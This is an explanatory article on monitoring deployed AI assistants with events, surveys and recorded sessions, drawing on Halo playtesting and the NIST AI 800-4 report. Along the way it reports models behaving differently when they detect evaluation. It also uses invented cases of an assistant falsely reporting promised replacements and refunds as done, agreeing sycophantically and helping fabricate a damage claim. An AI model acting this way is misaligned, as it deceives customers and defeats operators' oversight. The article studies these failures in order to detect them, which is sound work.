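# Monitoring deployed AI systems with logged events, user surveys and recorded sessions

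## The three kinds of record and the game-testing method that joined them

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves while people are using it. The systems discussed here run on language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own. These systems answer customers' questions, search documents or write code. A deployed system consists of the model, the operator's instructions to it, the tools it can call on (such as a database of orders), the surrounding software and the servers. A fault in any of these can cause a bad answer.

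Operators can monitor a deployed AI system through three kinds of record. An event is a time-stamped entry that software writes automatically, such as "response regenerated" or "tool call failed". An in-situ survey is a short question put to users during or right after use. A recorded session is a replayable record of one continuous stretch of use by one person. It can be a transcript of the conversation, a log of each step the system took, or a recording of the screen. Video-game studios used the same three kinds of record in the 2000s to find out where players struggled, and Microsoft's games division combined them into a single method.

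### One session in three records

Take an invented customer-support assistant for an online shop, with 100,000 sessions a week (this figure and all others about the assistant are invented). In one session a customer writes that a kettle has arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a new one. The assistant looks up the order, offers a replacement and asks the customer to confirm the address. The customer confirms, and the assistant replies that the new kettle is on its way. A user message and the system's response make one turn, so this session has two. The software writes these events:

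| Time | Event | Context stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Session started | Software version 3.1, English, web chat |
| 14:02:31 | User message received | Turn 1 |
| 14:02:33 | Tool call failed | Order lookup, timed out |
| 14:02:35 | Tool call succeeded | Order lookup, second attempt |
| 14:02:38 | Response sent | Turn 1 |
| 14:03:05 | User message received | Turn 2 |
| 14:03:09 | Response sent | Turn 2 |
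| 14:03:20 | Survey answered | "Did this solve your problem?" Yes |

The linked events of one request form a trace. For the first turn, the trace runs from the customer's message through both attempts at the order lookup to the response. A full trace would also include every call to the model.

The failure is in the second turn, where the assistant promises to send a kettle. To do that, it has to call the shop's ordering tool, but the log contains no such call, so nothing will ship. The failed lookup at 14:02:33 did no harm, because the second attempt worked two seconds later. The survey answer is "yes" because the customer believed the assistant, and the transcript reads as a polite, competent conversation that ends in a promise. To find the fault, a reviewer has to compare the promise in the transcript with the log. Otherwise the customer finds it a week later. A failure like this one,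 followed by no complaint and no unusual behaviour, is called a silent failure.

### Why tests before release are not enough

The shop could have tested the assistant on a hundred complaints about damaged goods before launch without finding this fault. If each session has an independent 1 in 500 chance of the fault, a hundred test conversations would miss it with probability 0.998^100, or about 82%. After launch, at 100,000 sessions a week, it would affect about 200 customers every week.

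Rarity is only part of the problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers mostly run pre-release evaluations in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. The systems are also typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, and passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in service. Rao and colleagues want developers to complement pre-release tests with repeated measurement after release, and to use the findings to inform design and the next round of tests.

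Their report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, so a trial with a twentieth of the shop's customers would count. "Monitoring" covers any type of measurement, continuous or not. The report covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes topics such as how fast companies adopt AI or how AI affects the economy.

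The Center began with 23 papers that either described real monitoring cases or advanced the methods for measuring systems in use, and drafted a list of categories from them. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025, two with outside stakeholders and federal agencies and a larger one with the NIST AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten agencies. The staff expanded the set to 87 papers by following citations and collecting participants' recommendations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the excerpts from the papers went into the same scheme. This work produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented assistant.

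| Category | Question | A possible measure for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of promised replacements that appear in the shop's order records |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Order lookups that time out, by server group |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of customers who say they understood the answer |
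| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain another customer's address |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Sessions that lack a legally required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers with little English lose refunds that others receive |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A promised kettle that never ships is a failure of functionality and, to the person waiting for it, also a failure of quality. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have underexplored human factors, the category in which they also found the widest range of difficulties. It could also reflect who came to the workshops. The report collects expert opinion and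 published work but does not test monitoring methods against each other, so it gives operators a good list of things to monitor but less help with how to monitor them. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

Software companies were monitoring their products long before language models existed. By 2008, the practice of building automated checks into every stage of a program's life was taking shape under the name DevOps, and similar tools for machine learning followed. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. In the kettle session, for example, the servers responded in seconds and the one error corrected itself, but a sentence referred to an action that never happened.

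### How TRUE joined the records

Game developers had faced a related problem. A game can run without crashing and still leave its players lost or bored.

Automatic logging of play was already familiar. Intelligent Artifice's *Gameplay metrics* (2015) quotes a 1999 account of the making of the shooter *Half-Life*, whose developers added simple instrumentation once players could get through most of the game. The instrumentation recorded each player's position, health, weapons and time, along with major activities such as saving. In *A Survey Method for Assessing Perceptions of a Game* (2005), Davis, Steury and Pagulayan described Microsoft playtests that used surveys to gather systematic, quantitative information on how consumers perceived a game, so that designers could improve it between rounds.

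TRUE, short for Tracking Real-Time User Experience, combined the two approaches and added video. Microsoft's games researchers published the method in 2008, and *TRUE Instrumentation* (Schuh, Gunn and colleagues, 2008) presented it to game developers in a usability handbook. *GDC2008* (Koster, 2008), a set of notes from that year's Game Developers Conference, records that the Microsoft group looked at whether people could operate the software, whether they had a good experience, and exactly how they were playing. The group used tracking software for the last of these.

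Researchers often analysed logged behaviour in isolation, and they could not explain it without data on people's attitudes, backgrounds and circumstances. The developers of TRUE therefore did not rely on tracking alone. From a log, researchers can tell that many players died at a bridge, but not whether those players missed the cover, misunderstood a weapon or were enjoying themselves. The developers hoped that others would adapt the method to complex systems outside games.

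The work starts with the designers' goals. If they want players to cross a valley in ten minutes, the software has to log when each player enters and leaves it. Drachen, Canossa and Sørensen (2013), who worked with similar data at other studios, say in *Gameplay Metrics in Game User Research* that the main challenge of such data is knowing what to look for and why. A stated goal also helps the researcher interpret the numbers. In playtests of one map of the multiplayer game *Fragile Alliance 2*, the causes of death suggested that computer-controlled opponents had a strong influence in the first 60 seconds. A researcher who didn't know that the designers had intended this might have taken it for a fault.

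Each event also needs context. An entry that records only "player died" is nearly useless. If it also records the place, time, weapon and enemy, researchers can plot the death on a map, add it to a table of causes and compare it with deaths elsewhere. The software version and turn number provide the same kind of context in the support assistant's log.

The software also asks people for ratings while they play. In some of Microsoft's tests, a box interrupted players every few minutes and asked them to rate how engaged, interested or frustrated they felt. A rating given in the middle of a level applies to that stretch of play rather than to the whole session, as an opinion given at the end would.

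The researchers then put events, ratings and video on a common clock, so they could match a log entry to the right seconds of the recording. In the last step, they started with a chart of all players, found where it departed from the design's goal, narrowed the data to that place and opened the clips behind it. Drachen and colleagues use the term drill-down analysis for examining data in more and more detail until an answer appears. In TRUE, this analysis could go as far as a recording of one person's play.

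### Halo 2 and Halo 3

The best-known use of the method was on *Halo*, a series of science-fiction shooters that the studio Bungie made for Microsoft. Nova's *Some hints about Microsoft Games User Research Methods* quotes at length from a 2007 *Wired* article about the tests, which the researcher Randy Pagulayan led. For *Halo 2*, his team built tools that recorded each player's location and when and where players fired weapons, rode vehicles, killed aliens and died. The team ran tests every week and analysed 2,300 hours of play by 400 people in under two months, an average of just under six hours per person. The problems it found included an alien that was far too powerful and a lava pit that too many players fell into.

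To investigate the pit, a researcher would first look at the map, where the deaths form a cluster, and then use a chart of how players died to separate falls from enemy fire. A high count doesn't by itself show a defect, because people play shooters partly for the danger, so the researcher would next check the players' ratings. Drachen and colleagues give an example of this kind of check, in which a team compares logged deaths with participants' reports to test whether the number of deaths on a map goes with how difficult players find it. If frustration rises where the falls occur, the researcher opens the video to distinguish between problems that could produce the same death counts and ratings. Players who see the lava but misjudge the jump need a shorter jump, while those who never notice the lava need better lighting or a different path. Microsoft's lab made this step quick by linking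 clips from every session to the individual progress reports, so that designers could watch a few games themselves.

Records of deaths also led the designers to change one of the multiplayer maps. A heat map, which colours each area by how often something happens there, showed deaths concentrated towards the base on the left. The army attacking from the right had a slight advantage, so the designers altered the terrain to give both armies an even chance.

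Sometimes one kind of record was nearly enough. On an early version of a *Halo 3* level called Jungle, the team plotted the positions of about 30 testers after half an hour of play. The dots were scattered all over the terrain, which meant that players were wandering instead of moving forward. "There wasn't much deep analysis to do here," Pagulayan said. Bungie reshaped the terrain so that at some points players had to drop from a ledge to continue, which kept them from drifting back. In a later plot, coloured by time stamp, dots of the same colour clustered, as they should when players advance together. The second plot is more valuable evidence because it tested the fix with the same measure the team had used to find the problem.

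Observations and players' own reports have known weaknesses. In a conference talk on its playtests, Valve (2009), the studio behind *Half-Life*, warned that the presence of observers can bias results and that one striking moment can slant how observers interpret the rest. Asking players to think aloud, which Pagulayan also did, helps with "why" questions and brings up details nobody had noticed. But it also interferes with play, and Valve called such reports inaccurate and biased. Group discussions add social pressure. These weaknesses are reasons to compare several kinds of record, and small studios still do so without Microsoft's laboratory. *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* (2026) describes a mix of observation, screen recording, surveys, interviews and logged data. Watching people play is useful in these studios partly because friends, relatives and anyone who knows that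 the developer is listening are less likely to criticise.

### From the playtest to the released product

The Halo playtests took place before release. Participants knew they were in a test, played for hours under observation and were interrupted by a box every few minutes. Their behaviour could expose a badly lit pit, but their opinions about a product they had not yet used for long were less reliable, as the same group discovered with *Halo 2*'s new system for matching players online. In Polygon's *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2*, the researcher John Hopson recalls that he and Pagulayan told Bungie that players hated the design and that the studio should consider alternatives. The designers refused. After release, players loved the system, and it became the standard for online play. Hopson calls the study the biggest miss of his career and partly blames affective forecasting, in which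 people try to predict how they will feel about something later.

Logging can continue after launch, when it can cover many more players. Three of the four case studies that Drachen and colleagues present date from before launch, but the fourth used a large post-launch data set to analyse causes of death in *Tomb Raider: Underworld*. *Mastering the Art of War* (Huang, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2013) used seven months of *Halo* matches from over three million players, far more than any laboratory could recruit, to study how breaks in play and the intensity of play affect skill. Drachen and colleagues find that large data sets suit broad conclusions about patterns of behaviour, while small ones usually serve more detailed questions.

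An operator of a deployed AI system works at the larger scale but still needs the detail. If a reviewer took three minutes to read one session of the invented assistant, reading all 100,000 sessions from a single week would take 5,000 hours, more than twice what Pagulayan's team analysed in the *Halo 2* round. The operator therefore has to use the events and survey answers to choose which sessions to review. Customers with a broken kettle also will not rate their frustration every few minutes, and most of them never agreed to take part in a study.

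Events are also harder to define for a support assistant than for a game. *Halo*'s software determines when a player has died, so it can log each death without error. A support assistant can fail in any sentence it writes, and its code does not detect failures such as promising a kettle that it has not ordered.

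## Deciding what counts as a failure when outputs are open-ended

Before a playtest began, the designers of *Halo* had a finite list of events to log, knew what players were trying to do, and had a rough idea of how often each event should happen. They treated the players' experience as the final measure of whether the game worked. Each round tested one fixed build of the game, and what happened in a match had no effect after it ended. An operator who uses this method to monitor an AI assistant makes the same six assumptions, and none of them fully holds.

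### A medal that was too easy to win

The studio 343 Industries ran a public beta test of the multiplayer game *Halo 5: Guardians* from 29 December 2014 to 18 January 2015, according to Halopedia's *Halo 5* page. Xbox Wire's *Halo 5* announcement reports 20 million matches and 2.5 million hours of play.

In Halo 5, players could win a medal called Combat Evolved for a difficult trick. They had to throw a grenade so that the explosion flung a weapon through the air, and then catch the weapon in flight (Fossbakk, 2015, *The Tech Behind Halo 5*). The designers expected this to be rare, but Linn, in *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5*, reports that players appeared to be winning the medal every few minutes.

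DeLine's *Improving the Halo 5 multiplayer experience* describes the two Microsoft Research tools the team used to investigate: Trill, an engine that analyses data as it comes in, and Tempe, a web service for exploring the results. Tempe linked the awards to videos of play, which showed players throwing a grenade at a weapon, waiting for the explosion, then walking over and picking the weapon up. Corden's *Microsoft Research joins 343 Industries on the hunt for Halo 5's bugs* reports that being inside the blast radius was enough to make a weapon ready to award the medal.

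The software had logged every medal correctly, but the rule for awarding medals was faulty, and no log entry was marked as an error. The team noticed the problem only because the designers had meant the medal to be rare, and its frequency, as DeLine put it, "didn't make any sense to them".

Even when the intention is known, a count needs a unit, and DeLine's "every few minutes" doesn't have one. One medal every three minutes across the whole beta would come to about 10,000 medals in three weeks, or one for every 2,000 matches. That sounds rare enough, so the figure presumably refers to a much smaller set of matches.

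Suppose a shop's support assistant gives 170,000 answers in a week. The shop has no target number of answers, so the operator can't tell whether this is too many. A fall to 150,000 could mean that the assistant has become more concise or that customers are giving up sooner.

### Events without a list, goals without a designer

Part of the first assumption carries over. An assistant's software can determine whether a lookup timed out, whether the assistant called the refund tool and how long the customer waited. These events form a finite list, and software can detect them with the same certainty as deaths in *Halo*. But the assistant's sentences can be wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance.

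Labels that a reviewer attaches after reading the session can replace the missing events. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They read samples by hand and defined seven patterns of failure that users do not flag, plus a catch-all for the rest. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations. A language model that labels or scores sessions by written criteria is called an automated grader. Over 99% of the unflagged failures fitted at least one of the seven patterns, and the grader used the catch-all for only ten conversations.

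This result seems to support using a finite list, though it is partly due to the instructions. Under the definition of the catch-all, the grader was to use it sparingly and prefer a named pattern if one fitted "even partially". The named patterns are also broad. For example, "silent mismatch" covers any plausible response to a goal that the user didn't have. A label like that can direct a reviewer to a session, but it gives an engineer much less information about what went wrong than a specific one such as "fell into the lava".

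The silent mismatch is possible because the user sets the goal of a conversation, whereas the designer sets the goal of a game. The testing firm PlaytestCloud describes the researcher's job as measuring how well a game helps players make sense of what the designer intended. The operator of an AI system usually has to guess what the user intended. Clio, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, summarises how people use its models, but Rao and colleagues note that its developers acknowledge they cannot definitively determine what a user intended by a request.

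One remedy is to ask users what they were trying to do. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension with a short form in which ChatGPT users describe the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rate their satisfaction and link the transcript. A reviewer who knows the user's purpose can tell when an otherwise good answer addresses the wrong question. The shop could more easily list the tasks its assistant is meant to do and judge it on those.

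Even a listed task doesn't specify how the customer wants it done. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated users with different temperaments. One user doubts himself and asks the assistant to check a questioned fact against the account or order record. With him, the assistants averaged 78.71 for completing tasks, their highest score with any user, and 37.13 for meeting the user's needs, their lowest. Some completed the task but earned nothing for needs, while one that sought confirmation first earned full credit on both. If the right kettle ships but the assistant skipped a check the customer asked for, the shop has to decide whether to count that as a failure.

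### Rates without an intention, users without the answer

According to a magazine article that Nova quotes, the lava pit was a problem because "too many" players fell into it, which implies that some smaller number would have been acceptable. Unlike a kettle, which no customer wants cracked, a game needs some failure to be fun. The researcher John Hopson, in remarks reported by Game Developer, assumes that players have an "ideal level of failure".

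For some events, the operator can set the intended rate at zero. For example, the assistant should never promise a replacement without ordering one or show a customer someone else's address. For other events, another part of the business may have a reference rate. Suppose warehouse staff know that 2% of kettles arrive damaged, but the assistant sends replacements for 9%. Somebody should then review the sessions.

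Where neither applies, the operator can use a baseline, the normal level and variation of a measure. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked whether such baselines existed and wanted thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. But a baseline is a weaker reference than an intention. If the assistant has promised about 200 kettles a week without ordering them ever since launch, the baseline is 200 a week, and an alarm triggered by changes will never go off.

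User feedback is also less decisive than it is in a game. If players enjoy a dangerous bridge, the bridge is fine, however often they die there. Customers are likewise the best judges of whether an answer was clear or rude, but they are poor judges of whether it was true, since they asked because they didn't know. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found that 57.5% of the simulated customer-service conversations that human annotators rated as satisfying had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample. The operator should keep asking customers about the things they can judge and find another source for the rest.

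### Builds that change and effects that last

Game studios choose when to update their games and know what they changed, but an operator who rents a model from a vendor may not. Rao and colleagues list keeping up with rapid vendor releases among the barriers to monitoring. The shop can also make a correct answer wrong without changing the software, for example by shortening its return period. Each logged event therefore needs to include the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools, and reviewers should judge each answer by the policy in force when the assistant gave it.

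Changing the model can also change the kinds of failure that a definition has to cover. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message requests from the old conversations and had four newer models answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again ones that a user would not have flagged. The graders had marked 74 of the original responses as drifting off topic, but none of those from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the number of responses that delivered more than the user had asked for rose from 344 to 558. An operator who had defined failures only by the old model's faults would have recorded the improvement but missed this increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three graders, so its own figures deserve some caution.

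The last assumption perhaps fails most completely. A player who dies in a match can start another, but the customer who believed a replacement kettle was coming still doesn't have one a week later. Some effects take longer to appear, and others are spread too thinly to see in a single case, according to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Suppose the assistant slightly favours the shop's own brand, so that each customer pays £3 more than necessary (again, an invented example). No single conversation looks like a failure, but together the customers lose a good deal of money.

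To follow effects past the end of a session, the operator has to link the session to later records, such as dispatches, refunds and repeat contacts about the same order. Waiting for these records delays the failure count. If the shop allows a week for repeat contacts, it cannot finish Monday's count until the following Monday.

### Five kinds of failure

Different kinds of failure leave different records, so the operator needs to classify failures before deciding how to look for them. Most of what can go wrong in the support assistant falls into five kinds.

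A **service fault** is a technical failure that affects the customer. For example, the order lookup times out on every attempt, and the customer gets an error message. The failed lookup in the kettle session doesn't count, because the retry worked and the customer had no trouble.

In the second kind of failure, the assistant **does not complete the task**. For example, a customer asks the assistant to change a delivery address. The assistant politely explains how address changes work, but the customer leaves with the old address still on the order.

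The assistant may also give a **wrong answer that the user notices**. For example, it tells a customer that the return period is 14 days, and the customer replies that the website lists 30. But neither the user's objection nor the assistant's apology proves that the answer was wrong. On one question in *PersonaChatBench*, 17 assistants first gave the preferred answer under the scoring criteria, and 16 of them withdrew it when the user challenged it.

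One kind of failure is a **wrong answer that the user believes**. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that the return period is 14 days might believe it and keep a faulty toaster. Such errors can occur even in a completed task. In one *PersonaChatBench* case, the assistant wrote a working program and gave the right numerical answer, but explained one of the steps incorrectly.

The fifth kind is a **response that the user likes but that harms the user or others**. For example, a customer mentions having dropped a kettle and asks for help writing a complaint that it arrived broken. The assistant writes a persuasive complaint, and the customer gets a refund at the shop's expense and gives the assistant the top rating. Sycophancy, in which a model matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, can also harm the user. A customer who is sure that a kettle with a frayed cord is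 safe may be pleased when the assistant agrees, and keep using it.

One session can contain several kinds of failure. In the case of the unsent kettle, the system left a task uncompleted and also made a false statement that the customer believed, so reviewers should be free to apply both labels.

| Kind of failure | Events | In-situ survey | Recorded session | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
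| Service fault | Yes: errors and time-outs | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Task not completed | Yes, if the software logs tool calls | Only if the customer already knows | Yes, if the reviewer can see the tool calls | Needed to be sure: the order or refund record |
| Wrong answer, noticed | Rarely | Yes, if the customer responds | Yes: the customer objects | Useful: the policy text settles who was right |
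| Wrong answer, believed | No | No, the rating may be high | Only if the reviewer knows the right answer | Needed: policy text, test result or expert review |
| Liked but harmful | No | No, the rating may be high | Only if the reviewer has a written rule about the harm | Needed: expert review, or later data on the people affected |

The bottom two rows matter because users often leave no sign of trouble. Potts and Sudhof's grader found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt indication of a problem. The user reacted openly in 12%, and the remaining 9% contained both problems the user caught and problems the user missed.

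The 79% of failures that went unflagged may include answers that users did not believe. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message that could contain an objection. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying. The transcript is the same whether the user noticed the error or believed the answer. Among conversations with several turns, 50% of failures went unflagged. The labels also come from a language model, although one far more capable than those that wrote the original answers.

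Ojewale and colleagues chose the opposite rule. In their two-week pilot with 26 students, they counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or satisfaction rating signalled an unmet goal, and they refused to infer failure from the transcript. The failure rate was 23.1%. The two studies covered different people and different models, so their rates aren't comparable, but any operator has to make the same choice between definitions. Ojewale and colleagues' rule uses the student's own idea of success, but it also counts a wrong answer as a success whenever the student believed it. Under that rule, the shop would not count the missing kettle as a failure, because the customer answered "yes" to the survey.

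An outside check avoids this problem because it relies on something that neither the assistant nor the customer wrote. For a coding assistant, this might be a test that runs the program. For the shop, it is the order record, the refund ledger or the policy text. For medical or legal advice, it may have to be an expert's review of a sample of answers.

The refund ledger shows directly whether a promised refund went out. The number of customers who come back to demand a refund is weaker evidence, because it includes only those who noticed that something was wrong. Rao and colleagues quote a finding that the correct labels for a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. The operator can usually check every order but only a few hundred pieces of advice.

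### What a narrow deployment restores

Failure is much easier to define for a support assistant than for a general chatbot. People use a general chatbot for poems, tax questions and company, and it may be close to impossible to define failure across those uses well enough to count it. With a support assistant, the shop can list what its customers come for: a replacement, a refund, a cancellation, a new address, the status of an order, an explanation of a policy. Most of these requests end in a change to a database, which the software can log as reliably as *Halo* logs a death.

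In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon ran 25 configurations of 14 models through a benchmark of 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and collected about 3,700 transcripts. A language model plays the customer, and when the conversation ends, a program compares the state of the database with the state the task requires. Scoring the airline tasks needs no judgement, and scoring the retail tasks needs very little.

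Failures were not obvious even in this narrow setting, where every task had a listed outcome. Of 1,485 failed conversations, 96.5% ended normally and only 3.5% broke off early, so an operator who logged only whether each conversation reached its end would have missed nearly all of them. The listed outcomes help identify failures only when someone compares them with the database.

Evidence from the tools also helped automated graders. One grader saw the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. A second grader saw neither the tool calls nor the goal and judged only how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it called satisfying, 32.7% had failed. The first grader was more useful, but it still accepted too many failed conversations to replace the database check.

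Each benchmark task was written with a correct final database state, which a shop doesn't have for real customers. The shop can check whether its records match what the assistant promised, and whether the promise matched the policy. But it can't tell from its records whether a customer wanted a replacement or would have preferred the money. Bodhwani and colleagues point out that their customers' instructions were synthetic and that nobody has yet tested how well the results carry over to live customers. So the reply to the sceptic works for the first two kinds of failure and for answers that can be checked against a policy text. It does little for the fifth kind, because the false damage claim leads to a refund that looks normal.

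### Writing a definition that two reviewers would apply alike

A first definition of failure might be "The assistant failed to resolve the customer's problem." Two reviewers could apply this sensibly to the kettle session and still disagree. One reads the transcript, finds a courteous offer and a grateful customer, and passes the session. The other checks the order record, finds no order, and fails it. They disagree because the definition doesn't specify what evidence to use, when to look, or what "resolve" means.

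A usable definition covers one failure at a time and settles these points in writing. For the kettle it could read as follows.

| Part of the definition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | Promise without action |
| Unit | One session, counted once however many promises it contains |
| Count it when | The assistant states that it has carried out or will carry out a replacement, refund, cancellation or address change, and the order record shows no matching action 24 hours after the session ends |
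| Do not count it when | The customer withdraws the request before the session ends, or the assistant passes the case to a member of staff and the log contains the hand-over |
| Evidence | The transcript for the promise, then the order record for the action; ignore the survey answer |
| If evidence is missing | Mark "cannot tell" |

Reviewers also need to see the definition applied to awkward cases, because those are where they will disagree.

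| What happens in the session | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reports that a new kettle is on its way, and the record shows no order | Failure | A promise with no action |
| The assistant promises a kettle, and the record shows a toaster | Failure | The action doesn't match the promise |
| The first order lookup times out, the second works, and the kettle ships | Not a failure | The action exists |
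| The customer accepts a replacement, then decides to keep the old kettle | Not a failure | The customer withdrew the request |
| The assistant explains how to ask for a replacement on the website | Not this failure | It promised no action of its own; it may still have left a task undone |
| The assistant promises to "look into it" | Not this failure | Looking into something isn't one of the four actions; note it for a later definition |

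The failure count can be badly wrong if it doesn't exclude withdrawn requests. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, and it measures completion against the user's original instruction. Of the 343 cases it classes as lost actions, 138 involved an agent that had correctly stopped at the user's request. The simulated users considered 62% of those stopped tasks done. A shop that scored every session against the customer's opening message would likewise count it as a failure when the assistant correctly stopped at the customer's request.

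A wrong answer needs its own definition, with a different source of truth. The label "Wrong policy statement" could apply whenever the assistant gives a return period, price or delivery time that differs from the shop's published policy at the time of the session. Reviewers would apply it whether or not the customer objected, so that it includes both errors the customer noticed and errors the customer believed. To separate the two, reviewers would also answer a yes-or-no question, "Did the customer dispute the statement?", which is more reliable than guessing what the customer believed.

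Breaking a judgement into small, observable questions probably helps reviewers agree. When Potts and Sudhof had two language models label failures directly from the transcripts, the models agreed 86% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the models worked from a report of specific signals, such as whether the user had repeated a request. However, both models received the same report, so they would have shared any mistake in it. Agreement makes a count repeatable, but an outside check is still needed to show whether the count is right.

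The shop should therefore test a draft before relying on it, by having two reviewers apply it separately to the same 50 sessions and compare their verdicts. When the verdicts differ, the reviewers should first look for a gap in the draft's wording, because if one of them just gives way, the disagreement will recur. In a study by Ojewale and colleagues, two researchers labeled every conversation independently before settling their differences. They worked in a fixed order, starting with the student's stated purpose and outcome.

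A drawback of tight definitions is that they draw attention to whatever is easiest to check. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are available. "Promise without action" is easy to define because the shop already keeps order records, but it has no record of customers whom the assistant flattered into a bad decision. Reviewers should therefore have an "other" label with room for a one-sentence description. When reviewers describe the same problem several times, such as the assistant helping customers invent damage, the operator can use those descriptions to write a new definition.

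## Choosing which events to log

Reviewers can apply a definition such as "promise without action" only if the log contains the assistant's tool calls and a way to find the matching order. The shop can change its definition later and review old sessions again, but it can't recover details its software didn't log. Collecting everything doesn't solve the problem either. Participants in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues felt that operators should think harder about what they can learn from the usage data they already hold. The operator should therefore list the questions people will ask later and work out which fields would help answer them before choosing events.

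### An event schema

A schema is a fixed list of the fields that an event can have. This one would suit the invented support assistant.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:09.2, server clock | What happened first? |
| Event name and schema version | "Response sent", schema 6 | Does this name mean what it meant last month? |
| Session identifier | S-2208 | Which events belong to one stretch of use? |
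| Trace and step identifiers | R-7731, step 6, part of step 5 | Which request set off this tool call? |
| Pseudonymous user identifier | U-5c1 | Did the same customer come back? |
| Model requested and model served | "large", "large-0814" | Did the vendor change the model? |
| Version of the instructions | 22 | Which instructions did the model have? |
| Versions of the software and tools | 3.4, refund tool 1.9 | Did the trouble start with a release? |
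| Server group | B | Does the fault affect only some machines? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | How much could answers vary by chance? |
| Task label | Refund | Which kinds of request go wrong? |
| Tool call and its result | Refund of £35, accepted | Did the assistant act on its promise? |
| Latency | 3.0 seconds | Which step kept the customer waiting? |
| Error | Time-out | What broke? |
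| User action | Stop, regenerate, edit, copy, undo, escalate to a person | How did the customer react? |
| Claimed outcome | Refund completed | What did the assistant tell the customer? |
| Checked outcome | No payment in the ledger | What actually happened? |

The pseudonymous identifier is a code that replaces the customer's name and stays the same across visits. It doesn't make the customer anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that, with identifiers for AI systems, timestamps and activity details could still help an outsider identify the user.

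Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. If two customers ask the same question and get different answers, an engineer can use the logged setting to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

The task label usually comes from a second model that reads the customer's message. That label can be wrong, so the log should include the second model's version too. Each user action should be logged with the identifier of the response it refers to, because "customer pressed stop" is of little use in a session with six responses if the log doesn't show which one was stopped. Even with the identifier, the action has to be interpreted, since a customer may copy an answer to use it or to complain about it.

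### A refund request, step by step

In another invented session, a customer writes that she returned a toaster last week and is still waiting for her £35. The table leaves out the session, user, version and server fields, which are the same for every event in the trace.

| Step | Part of | Starts at | Event | Result | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.0 s | Request received | Answered | 8.4 s |
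| 2 | 1 | 0.1 s | Model call | Requests an order lookup | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 s | Tool call: order lookup | Toaster, £35, return received | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 s | Model call | Requests a refund of £35 | 1.2 s |
| 5 | 1 | 3.0 s | Tool call: refund, key 9f2 | Accepted | 3.8 s |
| 6 | 5 | 3.0 s | First attempt | Time-out | 3.0 s |
| 7 | 5 | 6.0 s | Second attempt, same key | Accepted | 0.8 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6.8 s | Model call | Writes the response | 1.5 s |
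| 9 | 1 | 8.3 s | Response sent | Claimed outcome: refund completed | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 1 | 41.0 s | User action: copy | Customer copies the refund reference | – |
| 11 | 1 | Next day | Outcome check: refund ledger | No payment, because the card had expired | – |

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, so the support assistant is a simple agent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* starts with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, where the cause could be the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. The refund trace shows where the time went in our example. The three model calls took 4.0 of the 8.4 seconds. The failed attempt took another 3.0 seconds, more than a third of the wait, and a faster model would not have shortened it.

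The "part of" column shows which step set off which. Timestamps can't show this reliably because the steps may run on several machines whose clocks disagree. In large systems of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant, according to work that Rao and colleagues quote.

### Why a claim of success needs its own field

No money had moved when the customer copied the reference, although everything in the log pointed to success. The refund tool had accepted the request, the assistant had told her that the refund was complete, and she had seen no error. "Accepted" meant only that the refund was queued, but the model had reported it as "completed".

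An agent's report on its own work comes from the same model that did the work, so a misunderstanding that causes an error in the work can also make the report wrong. A properly ended conversation doesn't show that the task succeeded either, because nearly all the failed conversations in the retail and airline tests by Bodhwani and colleagues ended properly. The shop needs a separate program that reads the refund ledger and writes the result to the checked-outcome field, and the assistant should not have permission to write to that field.

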